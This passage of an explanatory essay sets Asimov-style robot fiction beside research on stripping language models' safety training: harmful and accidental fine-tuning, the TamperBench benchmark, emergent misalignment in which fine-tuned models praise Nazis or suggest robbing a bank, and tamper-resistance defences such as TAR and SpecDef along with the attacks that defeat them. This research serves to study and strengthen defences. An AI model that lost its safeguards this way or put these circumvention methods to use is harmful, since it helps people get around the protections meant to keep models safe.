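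Tik-Tok's own crimes fit both explanations, worn-out circuits and a delusion. If the delusion explanation is right, a robot with working circuits could kill once somebody persuaded it that it could. The difference would matter a great deal to the other characters, because circuits wear out one robot at a time and an engineer can replace them, while Tik-Tok could quickly end the delusion everywhere by telling the other robots what it knew. Tik-Tok is not a reliable witness, though, and it has an obvious reason to like a theory in which every other robot has been fooled.

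Either way, Sladek drops Asimov's idea that the laws are inseparable from the brain. He also gives the bleakest picture of a robot without rules, one that enjoys cruelty and hides it very well. But he was writing a satire on slavery. The robots in the novel work until they collapse, and their owners abuse them, sometimes sexually. Tik-Tok's cruelty might be what comes naturally to a mind without restraints, or he might have learned it from his owners. Sladek doesn't need to choose, because on both readings he is satirizing people who built slaves to resemble themselves and trusted a circuit to make them good.

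### Data's ethical program

Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, also has a positronic brain. The series took the name and the idea of a safeguard from Asimov, but made Data's ethics a separate program. Asimov thought nobody could remove the Three Laws because they were part of the brain itself. Grech, Scerri and Zammit, in *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, trace such "ethical subroutines" to the Three Laws and treat them as a machine's version of a conscience. They argue that safeguards of this kind may be vital to humanity's survival.

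In "Descent", a two-part story from 1993, an enemy switches off Data's ethical program. Data's brother, an android named Lore, has taken charge of some of the Borg, a race of people merged with machines. Lore has an emotion chip and transmits its negative feelings to Data, who normally has no emotions. The plan also requires Data's ethical program to be off. According to TV Tropes, a Borg prisoner named Crosis switched it off remotely.

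As a result, Data feels only anger and hate, according to TrekCore. Data locks up its friends and takes one of them, the engineer Geordi La Forge, away for an experiment that may kill him. La Forge had already guessed what was wrong. He could see the transmission through the visor he uses in place of eyesight, and he thought a particular energy pulse would restart the program. Captain Picard and the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi, steal a transmitter and produce the pulse. According to TrekToday, Data then begins to raise ethical concerns with Lore, and refuses to kill Picard when Lore demands it as proof of loyalty.

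In *Star Trek*, the ethical program can thus be removed and even restarted while the rest of the mind keeps running. The reverse happens in a later film, when damage to Data triggers a fail-safe that puts his ethical subroutines in direct control. According to *Ethical subroutine*, he knows nothing except right and wrong for a while.

According to the same article, Data still felt only negative emotions after the pulse, but could again choose whether to act on them. This is the most useful detail for comparing the episode with the other stories, because it separates the effects of the anger from those of the missing ethical program. Data is a trusted officer when it has its ethics and no anger, helps Lore when it has anger and no ethics, and disobeys Lore and spares Picard when it has both. The episode doesn't show how Data would act with neither. It might carry on as before out of habit,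 or it might be as indifferent as Caliban in the laboratory.

"Descent" also reverses Allen's idea of freedom. Caliban can choose because it has no laws, whereas Data needs the ethical program to choose, and without it acts on anger. Philosophers have argued both sides of this question about human beings for centuries. Neither plot is evidence for either side, since Allen and the *Star Trek* writers each invented a brain that fit their own view.

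At the end of the story, Data recovers the emotion chip from Lore but promises La Forge never to use it, having learned that emotions can make Data hurt its friends. The promise deals with the anger, but it would not stop someone else from switching off Data's ethical program again, as Crosis had done from inside a cell.

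## Language models whose safety training can be trained away

In Asimov's stories, a brain without the laws is harder to build than one with them, whereas a language model without safety rules is easier to build because a developer can leave out the safety training that follows pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model can write, translate and reason but has not yet learned to refuse anything. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual safety methods as embedding rules in a model that already exists.

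OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to answer every request and gave it no safety training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes work with this "helpful-only" model.

So developers can build a working model without the safeguards, but that alone doesn't show that anyone can remove them from a model that has them. Removing them might have been as hard as taking the eggs out of a baked cake, because safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's grammar and knowledge.

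### One line of code

Before chatbots were common, Vanderelst and Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory studied a simpler case in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016). They gave a 60-centimetre humanoid robot assistant a module they called an Ethical Layer, and a second robot played a human. The floor had two buttons, one that earned a reward and one that earned a penalty, and only the assistant knew which was which.

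About once a second, the Ethical Layer went through three steps:

1. It listed five things the assistant could do: nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up in each case, assuming that the "human" would go wherever the assistant pointed.
3. It scored each predicted outcome by how well the human did, and the assistant carried out the action with the best score.

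When the human set off towards the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the correct one. Otherwise it kept out of the way.

Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of the program that defined a good outcome and left the rest as it was. In one version, the assistant ignored the human and tried to get the reward for itself. In another, it waited until the human was heading for the correct button and then pointed to the wrong one, even though it gained nothing by doing so. A robot can therefore use the predictions it needs for protecting people to harm them instead.

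They conclude that building ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build, and that preventing misuse is beyond the scope of engineering and requires governance backed by legislation. They also consider having each robot check its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubt this would stop a determined designer.

Their point about prediction is convincing, and it applies to Asimov's robots too. But "necessarily" is a strong word for a result from one design. They had put the score in its own module, as an added safeguard from the start, so it isn't surprising that they could change it without breaking anything else. A language model has no separate line of code for safety that could be changed in the same way.

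### Safeguards lost by accident

Qi and colleagues found that people can weaken a language model's safeguards without meaning to. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, graded the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5.

They then fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A second harmless collection produced smaller increases, to 23.9% and 12.1%. When the researchers deliberately tried to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, the rate reached 91.8%.

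The models still did ordinary tasks well, so a customer would have had little reason to notice the change. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters, for example, would still see good letters. The lost refusals are like the missing insulation in Kletz's chemical plant. These models kept working after losing their safeguards, whereas George Weston assured his wife that a robot would stop working long before anything could alter its First Law.

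Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. New training may overwrite what the model learned earlier, or helpfulness and harmlessness may be inherently in tension, so that more training in helpfulness makes the model less likely to refuse. They also tried mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. With 250 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 it was still 22.1%, about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

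### TamperBench

By 2026, researchers had proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but they had tested them with different attacks and measures, which made the results hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test, *TamperBench*, and ran it on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Some had only been pretrained, and others were finished assistants. Five were versions of one Llama assistant to which other researchers had added defences.

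The benchmark has nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidents, in which somebody fine-tunes a model on harmless data. Six deliberately change the weights, and one interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs. A real attacker who failed once would adjust something and try again, so the researchers ran 40 trials of each kind of tampering on each model, more than 7,500 in total. They kept the most harmful result from each set of 40.

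The researchers counted a result only if the model stayed useful, which they defined as losing at most 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. A model that had answered 45% of the questions correctly still had to answer at least 40.5% correctly.

This limit makes TamperBench nearly a direct test of whether a model's safeguards are inseparable from its abilities. If they were, any tampering that removed the safeguards would also ruin the model, and no such trial would count. Some trials did ruin the model. When the researchers lifted the limit and looked only for the greatest harmfulness, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%, which makes it much less useful to a criminal even if it agrees to any request.

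The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A flat refusal scores 0, and detailed, convincing help scores close to 1.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering that stayed within the limit on lost ability. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Accidental damage was much smaller. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant that the five defended models came from, averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the deliberate kinds of tampering.

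These scores include whatever each model scored before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct started at 0.64, so much of its final 0.90 reflects safeguards that were already weak.

The five defended models did little better than the rest. One of them had a worst case of 0.87, against 0.88 for the same assistant without the defence. The defence that lowered the worst case by 0.12 also made the model much less capable. Before any tampering, that model scored about 18% on the exam, while the undefended assistant scored about 45%. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Removing an inseparable safeguard would take away the model's abilities, but this defence took away many of them when somebody added it, and tampering could still overcome it.

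Hossain and colleagues also tested seven published defences on three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Against a weakened attack, one defence held Qwen3-8B to 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. Defences may therefore stop careless or poorly equipped attackers, even if they don't stop capable ones.

Comparing finished assistants with models that had only been pretrained gives another reason to doubt that safety training leaves anything permanent. After tampering, the finished Qwen3-4B had a worst-case score of 0.85, and its pretrained version scored 0.89. In the Llama family, the finished assistants scored higher than the pretrained models, apparently because they wrote better answers. If post-training had built in lasting safety, the finished assistants should have been clearly safer in both families.

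The main limitation is that all the models tested were much smaller than the best open-weight models of late 2026. The researchers ran fewer trials on the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 0.86 and 0.93 after one kind of tampering. Both scored higher than the 8-billion-weight models from the same families, so size gave no protection in that range.

TamperBench also tests only refusals. A model that refuses to explain something may still have learned how to do it. If it hasn't, tampering that removes its refusals won't enable it to explain. StrongREJECT scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, not on whether they are correct, so a small model might score 0.9 with confident instructions that don't work.

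### From insecure code to bank robbery

A model that has lost its refusals will help with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful responses that nobody asked for. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that had security holes and never mentioned the holes. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They did not find it when the requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching, which suggests that the apparent deceit mattered, not the code itself.

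Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, but not by training on good advice about them. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

The rates of misaligned answers vary. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times each. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the one trained on risky financial advice and 27.3% for the one trained on dangerous sports advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

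In a much broader comparison, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They then tested the models for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score measures the share of a model's good behaviour that fine-tuning destroyed. It is calculated as (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* and *r′* are the rates of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning. A model that went from misbehaving 60% of the time to 80% would score 0.5.

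The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual internal design, and the fine-tuning changed only parts of it, which may be why its behavior hardly changed. Training on insecure code, as in the original experiment, gave an average rate of 0.00 across Domingues and colleagues' models on the original eight questions, although discrimination did increase.

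Measurement accounts for some of this variation. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and found rates of about 5%. A reported rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence that the harmfulness of the training data mattered. Rates of 27% or 40% are much harder to explain this way.

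Emergent misalignment also differs from the loss of refusals. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests and saw little change in how it handled them, but the model now gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

### How far Calvin was right

Susan Calvin thought that removing a clause from the First Law would change more of the Nestors' behaviour than that clause had governed. Emergent misalignment is similar in that a narrow change had wide effects. Her explanation, that only the First Law holds down robots' resentment of their masters, fits emergent misalignment less well.

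OpenAI's helpful-only model is the nearest thing to a test of that idea. It had no safety training to hold anything down, yet Wang and colleagues found no general malice in it. On 44 questions chosen to bring out bad behaviour, it scored 7%, because of a few narrow areas such as its replies to vulnerable people. When they fine-tuned it on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o did. What made the difference was the bad examples that the researchers put in. The absence of a safeguard had not been enough. (The comparison is imperfect, because the helpful-only model's makers had still trained it to be helpful, and Calvin never met a robot with that training and no First Law.)

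Wang and colleagues think the bad examples strengthen something the model already learned in pretraining. They found patterns of internal activity that correspond to unpleasant characters, and one of these, which they call a toxic persona, was active in all their misaligned models. Artificially strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made that model give misaligned answers too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns and found stories about villains and domination. If they are right, the model is generalizing from a few examples of a villain's behavior to the rest of the character, rather than acting out of resentment.

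Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. Models that had only been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Presenting the same training content in a different format, for instance as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by about half on average.

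If this explanation is right, someone could estimate the damage in advance, which is closer to Bogert's calculation than to Calvin's psychology. But Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models and data, so nobody can yet choose between them.

The comparison with Nestor 10 works best for detection. Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to repair a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair with up to 10,000 harmless examples. Their models passed the standard questions but could still give misaligned answers when required to format them like code.

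Diluting the bad data had a similar result. When a fifth of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the answers had to look like code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes containing poison, and the rest was ordinary recipes without fish. The model's answers were always harmless when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

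Nestor 10 passed Calvin's tests as long as it could behave like the other robots, and was caught because of physics it had learned at Hyper Base. Examiners can likewise catch these models by raising the subject of their later training. Nestor 10 was hiding on purpose, though, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the models were. The standard questions didn't touch the subject of the later training, and an examiner who doesn't know what a model trained on may not think to ask about a subject like fish.

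### Three months behind

A company that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights private, as OpenAI did for the GPT models in several of these experiments, can still block a customer or withdraw a model, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, says that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Safeguards hardly interfered with AISI's tests of two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

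How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared them with closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each leading open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models, so open-weight models could be further behind the best private ones.

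The gap also depends on the ability being measured. For cyberattacks, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months during most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, with the closed models and found a gap of six to seven months.

AISI regards the gap as preparation time. If a closed model learns to find a new kind of security flaw, defenders with access to it have a few months to fix those flaws before an open-weight model, possibly one that never refuses, can find them too. Nobody has run TamperBench's full set of trials on a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and fine-tuning a model that size takes far more computing power than fine-tuning one with 8 billion weights.

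Even so, the costs are divided very differently than in Gerrigel's argument, where anyone who wanted a robot without the First Law would have had to pay for fifty years of research that nobody else wanted. Someone who wants a capable language model without refusals can wait a few months for a company to pay for the pretraining and publish the weights, and then pay only for the fine-tuning.

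## Models designed to fail or resist when safeguards are removed

Since 2022, several research groups have tried to build language models that are closer to the robots George Weston describes, which would stop working long before anything could alter their First Law.

Some models are designed so that harmful retraining ruins them, leaving anyone who removes the safeguards with something useless. Others are designed to make harmful retraining so slow that few people would finish it. Banks use both ideas against thieves. Some cash boxes spray ink over the notes when someone forces them open, and a thick safe door takes a long time to cut through.

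Neither aim would make the safeguards fully inseparable from the model, because the developers always have a working model before they add the protection. At most, the protected models could fit Weston's claim about the finished robot.

### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

The idea goes back to *Self-Destructing Models* by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022). They wanted to publish models that stay useful for ordinary purposes but are so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". To measure success, they compare the best results an adversary can get from the protected model and from a model with random weights, using the same number of training examples for each. If the protected model does no better, the adversary has gained nothing from the pretraining.

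Their experiment used professional biographies in which "they" and "their" replaced gendered pronouns. The aim was to keep a very small language model good at recognising each person's profession but make it useless for recognising their gender, a stand-in for the kind of profiling an oppressive government might want. During training, a simulated adversary repeatedly adapted the model to the gender task for a few steps, and the researchers then changed the starting weights to make this adaptation go badly. Afterwards, the model could still recognise professions, but a more serious adversary, with 50 attempts at finding good training settings for the gender task, did about as well as it would have with random weights.

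This model gives an adversary no head start on one particular task, but it does not destroy itself as its name suggests. The developers had to choose the task in advance and collect data for it. That is manageable for recognising gender in biographies, but much harder for everything a criminal might ask a chatbot. Henderson and colleagues warned that people might become overconfident in the mechanism, and they expected adversaries to learn to overcome some versions of it.

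Later work made the model actually break. *SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense), by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), relies on the fact that fine-tuning a model towards a harmful answer also makes its previous answer to the same request less likely. In an ordinary assistant, that previous answer is a refusal, which the attacker wants to remove. SDD first trains the model to respond to harmful requests with a good answer to a different question. Asked how to bully a child online, it might reply with a few facts about J. K. Rowling. An attacker who trains the model to stop giving such replies also trains it away from fluent, accurate writing, which it needs for everything else.

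They built about 8,000 of these mismatched pairs, covering 14 kinds of harm, and used software to check that no answer was relevant by chance. Then they tested the method on the assistant Llama-2-7b-chat. Harmful fine-tuning lowered the protected model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%, from 47% to 29%. Harmless fine-tuning raised it slightly, to 49%. After training on 100 harmful examples, the undefended assistant gave answers with the worst possible harmfulness rating to 80% of harmful requests. The protected one gave no answers with that rating, though Chen and colleagues point out that some of its answers may still have been harmful to a lesser degree. The method worked less well on a version of the model that had only been pretrained. After the same attack, that version gave answers with the worst rating to 18% of harmful requests with the defence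 and 43% without it.

An assistant that answers a dangerous question with a short biography will look broken to anyone who hasn't read the paper, so Chen and colleagues made a second version that says it refuses before giving the irrelevant answer.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, aim for the same collapse more directly. Each training step moves a model's weights in the direction that most reduces its error on the data. Their method sets the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is, as nearly as possible, the opposite of the one that improves ordinary answers. Each step of harmful training then also makes the model less capable. Before any attack, their version of Llama 2 averaged 51% on four tests of ability, about the same as the original. After the strongest attack it averaged less than 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the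 tests.

Weaker attacks mostly left the model capable and harmless. But when the researchers attacked with kinds of harm that the defence had not covered, the mildest attack raised the model's harmfulness score from 3.8% to 11.7%, while its ability score stayed near 50%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers count a model as compromised if it scores above 10% for harmfulness and above 30% for ability, so the defence narrowly failed by their own standard, although the undefended model reached 27% for harmfulness.

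*CTRAP* (2025), short for "collapse trap", is the most literal version of Weston's claim. After enough harmful training, a model protected this way answers every question, harmless or not, with the word "error".

Weston thought a robot would fail because of its nature, whereas these models fail because someone has added a mechanism triggered by particular changes to the weights. An attacker who changes the weights differently may not trigger it. Wang and colleagues list as an open problem any attack that pursues a harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's abilities. TamperBench counts only attacks that leave a model useful, and none of the seven published defences it tested withstood every attack in the set.

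Some attackers may not need to retrain the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers from protected models without any fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A defence triggered by retraining does not stop such attacks. These defences rest on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model harmful material, but in many cases the model already learned it in pretraining.

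### Rehearsing the tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a safeguard that tampering could not easily remove, without relying on the model to collapse. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), rehearses attacks during training, much as Henderson and colleagues had done, but on a model with 8 billion weights. It has two stages:

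1. The developers add an ordinary safeguard. In the main experiments, it scrambled the model's internal handling of dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry or computer security.
2. They run a simulated attack of 64 training steps and measure how much of the safeguard survived. Then they adjust the model's weights so that the safeguard would have survived better, while also training the model to keep its other abilities. They repeat this 750 times.

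The choice of what to measure in the second stage mattered a lot. The researchers first tried to make the simulated attacker's errors as large as possible, but the errors rose sharply for a few steps and then the attacker recovered. Pushing the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words worked better, and held the attacker back for the whole simulated run.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

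| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering (average) | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

No earlier method did nearly as well. In biology, the best of the others averaged 61.3% after tampering. But TAR also lowered general knowledge by about 11 percentage points on average, as the last column shows. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attackers got harmful answers 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary assistant. The researchers reported that a few kinds of fine-tuning still defeated the safeguards, and expected later work could easily fix this.

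Retests found the protection weaker than first reported. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), including Peter Henderson, who had introduced self-destructing models, retested the published TAR model for biology in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three of the original tests five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed, a number that settles chance details of a training run. Two of the three attacks had originally failed completely, and the third had raised the model's score to about 45%. In the retest, the best of the five runs scored above 60% for all three attacks, not far below the model's score before it was protected.

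The original results were within the range that Qi and colleagues found, so Tamirisa and colleagues had not measured incorrectly. But an average over many attacks describes the typical attempt, and an attacker needs only one success. If a safeguard defeats four attempts out of five, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

Qi and colleagues would rather see defences rated like safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a specified set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer burglaries, and buyers can find out about these limits.

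They also doubt that TAR had removed the dangerous knowledge. The model's score recovered even after training on text that contained none of the blocked knowledge, so the answers must still have been in the weights. An early version of the TAR model could answer over 45% of the questions without any tampering when the examiners changed the question format. The later version fixed this but was overcautious about harmless biology.

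Other groups have found much the same. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which a small model with TAR gave harmful answers to 91% of requests after tampering, compared with 56% for one with plain safety training. The test measured refusals, where TAR had never performed well. The paper attributes the result to earlier defences rehearsing attacks that are too short, because simulating a long one for every adjustment takes too much computation. Its method, PATCHER, simulates a longer attack and reuses the result for many adjustments, which brought the rate down to 18%. With a different set of harmful training data, however, the rate was 71% for PATCHER and 76% for plain safety training, so how much PATCHER helps depends heavily on the data the attacker uses.

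TAR does seem to slow attackers down. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences by counting the steps each model needed to relearn blocked biology. At four of their five training settings, the TAR model took between 66 and 126 steps, compared with 20 to 33 for a model with an ordinary safeguard. At the gentlest setting, the TAR model did not relearn the material during the test. But tripling a process of about 30 steps still leaves one that takes very little compute. Rosati and colleagues wanted to know how much more tampering could be slowed.

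### How curvature limits the speed of training

Training reduces the **loss**, a number that measures the model's error on the training data. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a different setting of the weights. Each training step moves downhill using only the slope at the current position, and the steeper the slope, the larger the step.

Curvature is how quickly the slope changes from one place to the next. In a wide, shallow valley, the slope changes slowly, so long strides are safe. In a narrow ravine, a long stride lands on the opposite wall, higher than where it started, and the next stride is worse. Mathematicians write *L* for the fastest rate at which the slope changes anywhere in the region. Each stride is the slope multiplied by a number called the learning rate, and a standard safe choice for that number is 1/*L*.

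A toy landscape with two weights, *x* and *y*, shows why this makes training slow. Suppose the loss is ½(*Lx*² + *y*²), which is steep in the *x* direction and gentle in the *y* direction. With a learning rate of 1/*L*, one step takes *x* to the bottom but reduces *y* by only a fraction 1/*L*. If *L* is 10, *y* takes about 7 steps to halve. If *L* is 100, it takes about 69. The steep direction requires a small learning rate, which makes progress in the gentle direction slow.

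Rosati and colleagues start from two textbook results about the number of training steps, *k*. Both use the distance the weights must travel and ε, which is how close to finished the training has to be.

- In the worst case, where the landscape may be irregular, *k* ≥ (*L* × distance)² / ε².
- In the best case, where the landscape is a simple bowl and the attacker uses the best method that relies only on slopes, *k* ≥ √(2*L* × distance² / ε) − 1.

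(The ε in the first formula is the slope that remains, and in the second it is the loss that remains, so the two totals are not directly comparable.)

Suppose a defender makes *L* ten times as large and nothing else changes. In the first formula *L* is squared, so the number of steps rises by a factor of 100, from 1,000 to 100,000 for example. In the second *L* is under a square root, so the number rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, from 1,000 to roughly 3,160. To get a hundredfold delay even in the best case, the defender would have to raise *L* by a factor of 10,000.

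These formulas give a number of steps that guarantees success on any landscape of the given kind, but an attacker on a particular landscape may need fewer. The theory therefore explains why raising *L* should help, but experiments are needed to confirm that it does.

A defender could in principle increase the distance instead, but pretraining has already brought the weights close to where most tasks, including harmful ones, need them, and earlier attempts to move them further away did not work well. Another option is to surround the model with local minima where the loss is still high but every direction leads uphill. These are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and there are known ways to escape them. The remaining option is to change *L*.

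### SpecDef

Changing the curvature would be easy if damaging the model didn't matter. Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef (for "spectral deformation"), changes it without altering the model's answers.

A tiny model with two numbers shows the principle. It multiplies its input by 3 and then by 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 3. If the first number is changed to 30,000 and the second to 1/10,000, the output is still 3. But adding 0.001 to the second number now raises the output to 33, whereas in the original model it would raise it only to 3.003. Someone who only uses the model will never notice a difference, but someone who tries to train it will find that tiny adjustments have enormous effects, which means that *L* has increased.

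SpecDef does this to a few of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each layer contains a large table of weights that stretches some patterns in its input more than others. SpecDef multiplies the strongest of these stretches, 25 per layer in most of the experiments, by a large number, then inserts an extra layer that shrinks them by the same factor. The developer does this once, before publishing the model. It took less than 15 seconds for a model with 20 billion weights, far less time than TAR's 750 rounds of simulated attacks. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on standard tests changed by no more than about one percentage point.

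In theory, an attacker could cope with the higher curvature by taking very small training steps, but computers store weights with limited precision, so a small enough change rounds away to nothing. With a large enough multiplier, any step big enough to change the stored weights is big enough to risk damaging the model. On an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to relearn the blocked biology, at all five training settings, wrecked the model within a few dozen steps and left it no better than guessing. Three training methods designed to account for curvature did no better once the multiplier was large enough. SpecDef also worked on an image generator, where fine-tuning brought nudity back into none of 205 test images, compared with an average of 119 without the protection.

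Rosati and colleagues derived their method from a theory of slow training, but in most of their experiments it ruins the model, which probably makes it the closest thing so far to Weston's robot.

A SpecDef multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. In one test with a multiplier of 1,000, harmful fine-tuning passed its target after an average of 33 steps instead of 293, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model. The developer therefore has to test each model to find out how large a multiplier it needs. A more serious problem is that SpecDef blocks harmless training as well as harmful training. A hospital could use such a model as released, but could not fine-tune it on its discharge letters. Many people download open-weight models in order to fine-tune them, and both Self-Degraded Defense and the method of Wang and colleagues still allow harmless fine-tuning.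 Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions of SpecDef can raise the curvature only for particular kinds of data.

### What an informed opponent has to pay

The same paper proves that this kind of protection has a limit. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the network is built, the only way to raise the curvature without bound while preserving the model's answers is through its tables of weights. An opponent who understands this can make training fast again, and the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model. The theorem covers every method that controls training speed in this way, including future ones.

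An opponent can reduce the defender's multiplier to its *k*-th root by training a model *k* times as large. A multiplier of 1,000,000 falls to 1,000 if the model is twice the size and to 100 if it is three times the size. The defender can use a larger multiplier, but has to square it to double the model size the opponent needs. Starting from a million, the third squaring gives 10⁴⁸, which exceeds the limit of about 10³⁸ in the number formats language models usually use.

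Rosati and colleagues measured how much SpecDef hindered an opponent when they applied it to every layer of a small model with 360 million weights. With a multiplier of 100,000, the opponent needed a model about four times as large as the protected one. With a multiplier of ten million, the model had to be about ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. An amateur might give up at this point, but the expense is small for a company or a government because the original fine-tuning took only ten steps.

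All of this work concerns attackers who start from the protected weights. Rosati and colleagues exclude anyone with the budget to train a new model from scratch or to distil one, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker will not spend a large fraction of what pretraining cost. These exclusions are reasonable, since no change to one model's weights can stop people from making another model. Gerrigel's estimate of fifty years, however, was for the excluded option of making a new brain, and he never considered altering a finished one.

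The cost of building a new model limits what any of these defences can achieve. Once tampering costs more than that, a sensible attacker builds a new model instead, and any further resistance is wasted. Henderson and colleagues accepted this limit from the beginning, so they aimed only to make an adversary prefer starting from scratch. A defence that reached the limit would give excellent protection in Asimov's world, but for a language model that protection is worth only what pretraining costs at the time.

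The ceiling may be much lower, because the attacker can also pick a different model. Henderson and colleagues make this point about restricting access to models, but it also applies to their own proposal. If one company publishes a model that resists tampering and another publishes an equally capable one that doesn't, attackers will download the second. U.S. Robots didn't have this problem while it was the only manufacturer.

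### Preventing accidents and stopping opponents

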